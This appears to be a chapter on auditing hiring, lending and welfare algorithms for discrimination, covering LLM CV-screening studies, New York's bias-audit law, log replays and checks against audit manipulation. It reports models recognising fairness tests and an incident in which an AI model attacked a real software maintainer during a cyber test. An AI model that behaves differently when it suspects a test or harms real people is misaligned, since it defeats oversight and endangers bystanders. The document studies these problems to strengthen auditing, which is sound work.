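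A platform could defend showing adverts for lumber jobs mostly to men by saying that more men are qualified for the work. Imana and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by pairing adverts for jobs that require similar ones, such as selling cars and selling jewellery. If qualifications explain who sees an advert, women should make up about the same share of the audience for both. They ran adverts for real vacancies on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

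This design changes the advert and holds the audience fixed, which is the reverse of the usual query. It can't show that a particular woman would have seen the car advert if she had been a man. A platform that showed both adverts to too few women would pass, because the test only compares one advert with the other.

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, had more control because they could create the job seekers. On China's four largest job boards, they set up pairs of profiles that differed only in declared gender and a matching first name, then recorded which jobs each board recommended. The jobs recommended to the female profiles paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience. Their adverts also contained more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. The differences were small largely because 87.6% of the recommended adverts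 were the same for both profiles.

The timing of the queries helped Zhang and Kuhn find out where the gap came from. The gap existed before the profiles had clicked on anything and before any recruiter had seen them, so the boards must have been matching declared gender to the text of the adverts, which China permits. Over the next six weeks, the profiles applied for jobs at the top of their lists and the gap in stereotypically female language widened, which suggests that the boards were also learning from applications and recruiters' reactions. An auditor limited to one round of queries would have missed this effect.

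### Language models reading CVs

Auditors can run far more matched CVs through a language model than they could send to employers. Most studies that do this test a general-purpose model with a prompt the researchers wrote, rather than a hiring product. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many employers use such models without adapting them, but say that business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

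Castleman and colleagues asked nine models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, and in some tests let the model choose neither. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no, using real job postings and 24,024 pairs per model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also asked for a yes or no, but added details about the hiring company. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, decisions and rankings. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, among other things.

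| Study | Task for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no on one applicant | The one 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 points; 13 later models showed no clear gap or favoured black names by up to 3.0 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no, with company details | Gaps of up to 12 points, in favour of black and female applicants |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choice between two equals | White men had the lowest selection rates; GPT-5 showed almost no difference |
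| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, decision and ranking | No difference between groups survived correction for multiple tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | All five models gave men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

#### Different models

Studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants much as human employers had, and also favoured men. No later model they tested significantly favoured white names, and the recent GPT-5.4-mini showed no racial or gender gap. They think developers' efforts to train bias out of models first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

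Their averages also hide many individual flips. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The counts imply that about 2,180 of these favoured the black name and 1,460 the white one, a net gap of only three percentage points. The 15% matters more for a law that protects individuals, but some of those flips may be noise. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make each answer repeatable, though Vohra and Ravikiran warn that it doesn't guarantee this. Submitting some identical pairs, as Fabris and colleagues did, would show how much of the 15% to discount.

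#### Realistic context

Karvonen and Marks began with short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then kept that instruction and added the name of a real company, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

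Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

An auditor who read the models' written reasoning without comparing their decisions on paired CVs would have found no sign of discrimination. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and never mentioned either as a reason.

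#### Names and other signals

A name works as a test of race only if the model connects it with race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that, when asked to guess a user's race from a typically black name, Llama 3.1 identified the user as black in 5% to 11% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9% to 36%. A name might still influence a model that declines to guess, but if a study using names alone finds no gap, that may be partly because names are a weak signal of race.

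Stronger signals introduce other differences. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, and also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then tested the two kinds of change separately on 300 of the CVs with four of the models. The male-style descriptions raised the salary estimate in every test. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models when they were prompted to act as ordinary recruiters, but for only one when they were prompted to act as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent gender gap in the main result is therefore a response to adjectives the researchers chose. Men's and women's real CVs may well differ in this way, but an employer could argue that it is fair to reward a candidate described as "decisive".

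Karvonen and Marks met a similar problem when they signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. A model that favours Howard University alumni over Georgetown alumni might be responding to race, prestige or something else. Their best evidence that race was involved was that the gap shrank to below 2.5 points when they neutralised the open models' internal representations of race and gender. An auditor with only black-box access could not have run that check.

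#### Ratings, rankings and salaries

An earlier study of charitable aid by Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If that were general, it would explain much of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. The models' ratings favoured black applicants by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant after correction. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest in the aid study, but their lending and triage tests weren't precise enough for that.

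The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their race. The first applicant on a list of four gained about 0.11 places in the rankings, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a gap that would rarely affect a decision. In Castleman and colleagues' study, when one candidate was better qualified, the models made mistakes in favour of each group at similar rates. The differences appeared when the candidates were equally qualified and the right answer was to choose neither. Such differences may matter a lot in a search with many near-identical applicants, but very little when one candidate is plainly better.

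A model might select more women for interview and still predict lower salaries for them, in line with the average pay gap in the real labour market. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points in callbacks, while Keita and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model produced higher salary estimates for men. The two results don't contradict each other, but an auditor who ran only one of these tests would miss the kind of disparity the other detects.

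#### Models that recognise the test

Models can recognise a request to rank four identical CVs under different names as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models afterwards what such a request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference.

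To get a usable ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by putting CVs of varying quality in each list and rotating the names, so that across many lists every group had equally good CVs and list positions. Only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions then mentioned fairness. The method needs careful bookkeeping. In one of their side tests, black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower under a reworded prompt, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared matching applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

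### What the employer adds

None of these five studies used an employer's own prompt, cut-off or applicants, any of which can change the result. To see how much the cut-off matters, suppose a model scores applicants from 1 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and a typically black name lowers every score by two points.

| Employer accepts scores above | White names selected | Black names selected | Impact ratio | Flip rate |
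|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 2% |
| 95 | 5% | 3% | 0.60 | 2% |

The model, its bias and the flip rate are the same in both rows, but the first employer easily satisfies the four-fifths rule and the second fails it badly. An outsider who can measure the two-point penalty but doesn't know the cut-off can't tell which employer is under audit.

The applicant pool is just as hard to see from outside. *PopResume* (2026) offers a partial substitute, a set of 60,800 CVs in five occupations that preserves the links between demographic groups and other attributes in the US population. An auditor can use these CVs to separate gaps that arise through job-related qualifications from those that arise through proxies, but they are not the CVs of the people who applied to a particular company.

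A hiring pipeline also has several stages. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested one that first ranked applicants and then summarised their CVs, and found that the bias arose mainly in the ranking. A person can usually overrule the software at the end, but often doesn't. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 participants followed the recommendations of a biased AI up to 90% of the time.

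*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) therefore assesses the configured system, not the model alone. This distinction matters in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. A study of GPT-5 or Claude could suggest what to look for in Workday's product, but couldn't show how that product affected the plaintiffs.

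Some problems are also easier to find from the inside. When the UK's data protection regulator audited providers of recruitment AI, it found tools that let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics and others that inferred ethnicity or gender, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants can't see these filters, so someone posing as an applicant might notice that some candidates never hear back but would struggle to work out why.

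### Blocks, fake accounts and the law

Rottembourg, a researcher at the French institute Inria, sets four conditions for a black-box test of an online platform. The queries must represent the system's real activity and cover enough of the possible inputs to find serious harm. They must also be hard for the platform to recognise as fictitious and few enough not to disrupt the service.

These conditions can conflict. Fabris and colleagues kept to fewer than 200 queries a day to avoid disrupting the website. At that rate, the audit of 1,175 pairs worked out earlier would take 12 days, and detecting an effect half as large would take 47, during which the company might change its system. Rondina and colleagues spread their queries over many internet addresses, but the website still blocked their automated collection. They had to enter some profiles by hand and dropped several values they had meant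 to test, including 18-year-old drivers.

Fake accounts can also affect people outside the company. Recruiters occasionally contacted Zhang and Kuhn's invented job seekers. Zhang and Kuhn point out that an audit confined to the first round, before the profiles applied for anything, would avoid nearly all of this contact but miss what the job boards learn later. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of commercial AI tools, used made-up email addresses for fictitious applicants, and many later turned out to belong to real people. The dataset was withdrawn, and the paper now recommends using internet domains and phone numbers reserved for testing. These protect bystanders but make the applicants easy to recognise as fakes. For a live product, addresses that the auditor owns would be better, especially if the operator might answer auditors differently from customers.

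Creating fake accounts and collecting data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes several legal risks this creates for American researchers. A company can sue them for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if they copy protected material. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, has also deterred some researchers from testing at all. Even a weak lawsuit can stop a project if the researchers can't afford to defend against it.

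Auditors now face less risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles challenged the Act, and a federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms of service is not alone a crime under it. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren* (2021), but left open whether a company's written terms can limit who has authorised access. Neither decision stops a company from closing an auditor's accounts or suing for breach of contract.

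Consumer Reports proposes safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal liability in particular cases. It also recommends changes to computer-trespass, contract and copyright law, and rules requiring companies to publish more about their algorithms or give researchers access. A safe harbour that covered only lawsuits would not have helped Rondina and colleagues, whose obstacle was a technical block. To be useful for this kind of audit, a safe harbour would also have to stop companies from blocking researchers who keep to an agreed query rate and don't collect other people's data. A regulator has less reason to fear a lawsuit, but it can face the same automatic blocks if it tests a website without telling the operator.

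## Audits on records, logs and replayed cases

Testers working from outside usually can't see a company's cut-off or its real applicants. The company's records contain both, so an auditor who has them can measure how the system treated the people it judged. But the records show only what the system decided. To find out what it would have decided if one fact had been different, the auditor has to change that fact in old cases and run them through the system again.

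### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-known law that requires audits on an operator's records. Employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

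The auditor calculates impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample if the tool scores them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

The median is a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. The two employers in the earlier example, who used the same biased model with different cut-offs, had impact ratios of 0.96 and 0.60. Under the median rule, both would report about 0.96.

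Auditors must use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. In that case, they may use test data, which the law defines as any other data. They may not fill gaps by inferring a candidate's race or sex, for example from a name.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. In at least one case, the applicants' scores in the test data came from a random-number function, so the results had nothing to do with the tool.

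The law lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to contain identical results.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.80. The true share may be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the most successful group. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all belonged to the first group, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45 of 150) to 63% (95 of 150), depending on how many of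 them the tool selected. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80, but they acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

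Many employers appear to have published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. But employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some auditors had struggled to get the data they needed.

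Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 at the same companies. DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

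Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but they would still measure only disparate impact. An auditor can meet every requirement of the law without testing whether changing a candidate's race changes the result.

### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Each couple looked like a natural counterfactual pair, because the spouses shared finances but differed in sex. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

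The New York State Department of Financial Services had far more access than a customer when it investigated Apple Card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes several thousand pages of records and written answers, interviews with witnesses and complainants, and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Investigators looked for policies that treated women differently and used regression, a statistical method that can compare applicants while holding other recorded characteristics constant. They also asked the bank to explain its decision in each complainant's case.

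The Department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Among the couples who complained, the two spouses usually had different credit scores and often had different credit files. In some cases, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

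This is stronger evidence about disparate treatment than about disparate impact. If women have thinner credit files because couples more often put loans in the husband's name, comparing men and women with equivalent files removes that cause of unequal credit from the analysis. In describing its regression, the Department doesn't list the characteristics it held constant or give the size of any remaining gap, so readers can't tell how much this matters. The Department does call unequal access to credit a systemic problem.

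Queries alone would not have resolved the complaints. The bank used files from a credit agency, and an outsider can't easily invent a credit history. The bank also had a programme to keep sex out of its model. If that programme worked, changing only an applicant's sex would have left the credit limit the same, and the couples would still have had no explanation.

The Department checked the bank's explanations against its credit policy. A stricter test would have been to rerun a wife's application with her husband's mortgage history added. If her limit had barely changed, the mortgage would have been a poor explanation for the gap between their limits.

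### Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American lending platform whose model considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. It first attracted scrutiny because of a counterfactual query. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically black university, $3,499 more over a five-year, $30,000 loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University (WSHU, 2020).

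Upstart disputed the findings. Its co-founder said that Howard students were 46% more likely to get a loan under its model, Banking Dive reported. Both claims could be true, because a price quoted to one successful applicant does not show how many others the lender approves.

In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), let the monitor choose its tests after reviewing Upstart's data. The monitor and its statisticians worked with Upstart's model, its training data and records of real applicants, and could retrain the model to look for alternatives.

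Upstart didn't record applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. If the estimate gave someone a 50% chance of being black and a 50% chance of being white, that person counted as half an applicant in each group. Estimating race avoids the gaps that Local Law 144 leaves, but introduces some error. The monitor considered the estimates too unreliable to test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants.

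To measure disparities, Relman Colfax took real applications from the first quarter of 2021 and set the same loan amount and repayment period for all of them. It then ran them through the three stages of Upstart's process, which predict risk, set an interest rate and approve or refuse the loan. Differences in the amounts people had requested therefore could not explain a gap in approvals.

In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor found no evidence that any single input was acting as a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age. It warned that its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs. Black applicants had a lower approval rate than white applicants, with an impact ratio below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for further investigation.

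The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory model by retraining Upstart's model with different combinations of inputs and settings. It found one that would probably have been viable, but according to Relman Colfax's third report (2022), Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart repeat the search on later versions. By contrast, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had required Upstart to give notice of significant changes before making them.

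Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate an alternative model had to be. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy and is likely to score between 78 and 82 in practice. The monitor would accept an alternative that scored 79, because it falls within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. When both models assess the same loans, much of the noise cancels out, as it does in paired queries, so even a one-point loss may be statistically significant. The monitor replied that such a loss may still be too small to matter to the business. It warned that lenders would rarely adopt an alternative if every one had to match the existing model exactly, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

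Queries had been enough to raise concern about Howard. They could not have produced an alternative model or revealed the gap in approvals, which could be measured only with data on real applicants and estimates of their race. Before the monitor began testing, Upstart had stopped grouping universities by entrance-exam scores and had adjusted its treatment of institutions that mainly serve minority students. The monitor tested only the revised model, so it never established whether the original finding was correct, and it took no position on the advocacy group's study.

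### Rotterdam's welfare model

Until 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in 2023 in *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They could run the model on any profile they chose, so they changed characteristics such as sex, parenthood and command of Dutch, and compared the risk scores. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score.

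Black-box access would have been enough for this part of the investigation, because the journalists needed only to submit profiles and read the scores. But Rotterdam's model had no public form like those on insurers' websites, and the city supplied the inputs from its own files, so outsiders could not submit profiles. The journalists therefore needed the model itself to run any queries.

The training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, so the model may have learned partly from caseworkers' earlier choices about whom to suspect. An auditor who could only query the model for scores would know that poor Dutch language skills raised them but would have little idea why.

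### Replaying logged cases

Cen and Alur argue that auditors can attribute evidence from queries to the AI system more firmly than evidence from other forms of access. Records can show that a lender approved fewer black applicants, for instance, without showing which part of the process was responsible. A logged counterfactual probe combines the two kinds of evidence by starting a query from a real case:

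1. The auditor draws a random sample of cases from the operator's log, including refusals and decisions that staff later overruled.
2. The auditor replays each case unchanged, through the same version of the system, and checks that the result matches the log.
3. The auditor alters one fact wherever it appears in the case and runs the case again.
4. The auditor compares the altered replay with the unchanged one.

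The result of a replay audit depends on first checking that unchanged cases reproduce their logged decisions, a step that is easy to skip. Suppose an auditor replays 400 loan applications unchanged and gets the logged decision in 388. Nine of the 12 mismatches involve credit reports that the lender has since updated. With the original reports restored, 397 cases match. The auditor then changes the applicant's sex, and 20 decisions change. An auditor who had compared the altered cases directly with the log, using the updated reports, could have blamed sex for decisions that changed because of new credit data.

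If the system samples its answers, identical runs will sometimes give different answers, so the auditor can't require an exact match. The auditor has to run both versions of each case repeatedly, because the logged decision is only one draw and can't serve as the baseline.

The third step requires care with real files because an applicant's sex may appear in a form, a reference letter and a caseworker's note. If the auditor changes only the form, the system receives contradictory information, and its response may reflect the contradiction. The auditor must also decide what to hold fixed, as with any counterfactual query.

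Replays can show how much of a real disparity a given input causes. The trainee-selection software described earlier used test scores and postcodes, and chose 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An auditor with the log could replay all 2,000 applications, changing every postcode to a northern one. The software would then select everyone who scored above 30, which is 70% of each group, so the postcode accounts for the whole gap. Tests on invented applicants would show that postcodes affect decisions, but not how much of the gap among real applicants they explain.

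A log includes only people who reached the system. If an advertising platform never showed a vacancy to women, replaying the applications won't reveal it. Conversations are also hard to replay with changes, because a user who received a different first answer might have asked a different second question. An auditor can't reset a human reviewer's memory either, so the auditor may have to stop the replay at the software's recommendation and use past overrides as a rough guide to what staff would have done.

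Replays also use real people's data, and a careless replay could affect those people again. The auditor has to disconnect the system from anything that sends letters, moves money or requests a new credit check. For these reasons, it will often be safer to run the replay on the operator's premises or in a secure copy of the system.

### What a replayable log contains

A log that records only the applicant's name, the date and the decision may be enough to calculate impact ratios, but to replay a case, the auditor needs everything that could have influenced the result.

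| Log entry | What it should include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full text, files and earlier messages, as the system received them | The auditor replays a summary of a CV instead of the CV |
| Instructions | The system prompt and any template around the user's words | A gap that depends on details about the employer disappears |
| Model version | The exact version, with any later training | A change in the model looks like an effect of the altered fact |
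| Settings | Sampling settings, filters and cut-offs | The score matches but the decision doesn't |
| Retrieved material | Documents and records as they stood at the time | The system consults newer information |
| Tool results | Whatever outside programs or databases returned | A new search or price changes the answer |
| Final decision | The system's output, any human change and what the person was told | The auditor tests a recommendation that nobody followed |

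The prompt deserves as much attention as the model. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in hiring decisions mainly when the prompt described a real company, so an auditor who replayed those applications with a generic prompt would have missed most of the gaps.

A version number lets auditors replay a case only if someone has kept that version of the model. An employer that rents a model over the internet may have a complete log and still be unable to replay it after the developer withdraws the model. Even without a replay, the version number helps auditors interpret records. Gerchick and colleagues compared New York audits of the same tools in 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they found it hard to say what a change in the impact ratios meant.

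The law may already require operators to keep some of these entries. Replaying a case doesn't require information about race or sex unless the system used it, but the auditor will need that information, or an estimate of it, to compare groups. It can stay in a separate file so that the people who run the system don't see it.

### Replaying an AI agent

An agent is harder to replay than a loan model because it acts in several steps, and the result of each step affects the next. If an altered fact leads the agent to open a different web page, the log won't contain that page. The auditor then needs a simulated environment that can respond to actions the agent didn't take in the original run.

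A replay of an agent could examine incidents like one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, attacked a real software project and targeted its maintainer. Scientific American reported that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, in its recorded reasoning the model considered it likely that the website was real, but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic found a similar pattern in other incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A replay could test whether this mistake caused the attack. If it did, correcting the mistake should make the model less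 likely to attack.

To find out, an investigator would run the logged scenario many times in a simulated environment, half the time with the original instructions and half with those instructions plus a statement that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the test. The model version, settings and tools would stay the same. The investigator would then compare how often the model attacks with and without the statement.

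A clear fall in the attack rate would support the mistaken-identity explanation. If the rate stayed the same, the explanation would look weaker, but the investigator couldn't rule it out. A model that suspects a test may treat the added statement as part of it, and a modest fall might not show up in a small number of runs.

The recorded reasoning can help an investigator choose which fact to alter, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted. The institute had only a summary of it, written by a smaller model, and The Record reports that the smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue. An investigator who relied on the summary alone might accept the mistaken-identity explanation without testing it.

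## Checking that the answers come from the system in use

An auditor who submits pairs or replays old cases assumes that the system under test is the same one the public uses. But the operator may give auditors different answers from everyone else, which is audit manipulation, or change the system after the audit. The model may also respond differently when its inputs look like a test, even if nobody at the company intended it. An auditor can look for each problem by submitting the same cases in different ways or at different times.

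| What the auditor compares | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|
| The audit interface and the ordinary product, on the same day | The operator treats auditors differently, or has configured the two differently |
| The ordinary product during the audit and some months later | The system has changed |
| The same cases presented as an obvious test and as ordinary use | The model reacts to signs of a test |

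### Comparing the audit interface with real use

Companies often give regulators a dedicated interface for audits, which lets the company tell audit queries from ordinary ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect manipulation if the answers look fair, however many queries they send. The paper cites researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, which nobody could have noticed from the official interface alone.

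A discrepancy between the answers auditors get and the answers users get doesn't prove deception. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping recommendations, found that the interfaces for software developers showed different sources from the consumer products. An audit of the developer interface therefore can't replace an audit of what shoppers see, even if the company is honest.

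Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking some of the audit answers against a source the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the ordinary user interface. The two sources rarely match perfectly. In a hiring audit, for example, the audit interface may have a gender field while real applicants only upload a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. In their data, a simple rule for French names was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 checks of an honest company, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, with less than a 5% chance of more than 12. An auditor who finds 20 has good reason to suspect manipulation.

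The auditor has to get the error rate of the guesses from an outside source, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate it to explain away real mismatches.

In a simulation, the company's real model had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. The company could raise this to 0.80 on the audit interface alone by changing 32% of the women's refusals to acceptances. An auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time, and one who cross-checked about 340 detected it every time. The 70% is puzzling because the paper's own formula gives near-certain detection with 127 checks, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many checks a regulator needs.

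Data from real users has a more basic limitation for counterfactual queries. It covers only the real applicant in each pair, because the altered twin never applied. If the company copied the real applicant's answer to the twin, every comparison with real users would still match. Goyal and colleagues' probe could not detect this kind of substitution from yes-or-no outputs.

To check the altered half of each pair, the auditor has to submit it through the ordinary product without announcing the test. Suppose the answer changes within 3 of 300 pairs (1%) submitted through the audit interface, but within 18 (6%) when the same pairs are submitted through ordinary accounts on the same day. That difference is unlikely to be chance if the system gives repeatable answers. The regulator could then ask the company to explain particular cases.

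*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) states that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. A regulator could give notice that it will test a company during the coming year without saying when or through which accounts.

### Using knowledge of plausible answers

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what good answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to appear fair will usually make more mistakes, so the auditor checks both the gap between groups and the number of errors. The set has to stay private because a company that had seen the cases could choose answers that pass both checks.

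This method is weak because even a company's real model makes mistakes, so the auditor must tolerate some errors. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 cases, 500 from each group, and tolerates up to 200 errors. If the real model makes 150, the company can alter 50 answers without exceeding the limit, even if every alteration is wrong. Changing 50 refusals to acceptances in the group with the lower acceptance rate would narrow the apparent gap between the groups' rates by ten percentage points.

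The experiments gave similar results. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise attributes of celebrities in photographs. A manipulative company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, in most cases nearly all of the original gap. Even when they increased the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000, a company could still hide some of the gap on every task except recognising smiles, which was easy enough for the auditor to set a tight limit on errors.

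The method also doesn't work if the correct answers already give both groups equal acceptance rates, because altering the answers to look fair then brings them closer to the correct ones. Counterfactual pairs probably have the same problem. The correct loan decision is normally the same for both halves of a pair, so copying one half's answer to the other need not add errors.

### Detecting a change of model

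The simplest check after an audit is to send the old queries again. If the system is supposed to give repeatable answers, a different answer shows that something has changed. Identical answers are much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the company has seen those queries and could preserve its answers to them while changing others.

Choosing the original queries more cleverly may not help. Godinot and colleagues extend the result on random sampling described earlier to models that can fit any moderately sized set of audited answers and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large modern models can. For these models too, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling. An auditor who doesn't know the type of model is in the same position, since they can't rule out a very flexible one. A regulator should therefore ask what type of model the company uses before designing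 the audit, and send new queries as well as old ones afterwards.

#### Statistical tests

Language models usually vary their answers, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two interfaces serve the same model:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to both interfaces, about ten times each.
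2. For each prompt, the auditor takes pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same word or character.
3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs from the first interface (A), pairs from the second (B) and pairs with one answer from each (C), and calculates the distance A + B − 2C.
4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the interfaces many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

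For example, if two answers from the same interface match at 12 positions on average and two answers from different interfaces match at nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both interfaces served the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect watermarking or quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). It detected every replacement with a model from a different family, and about 75% of replacements between some closely related Llama models. It could also often detect extra training on computer code using prompts about Wikipedia articles, which suggests that an auditor need not know exactly what the company changed.

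Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta published, and some differed by as much as a different model would.

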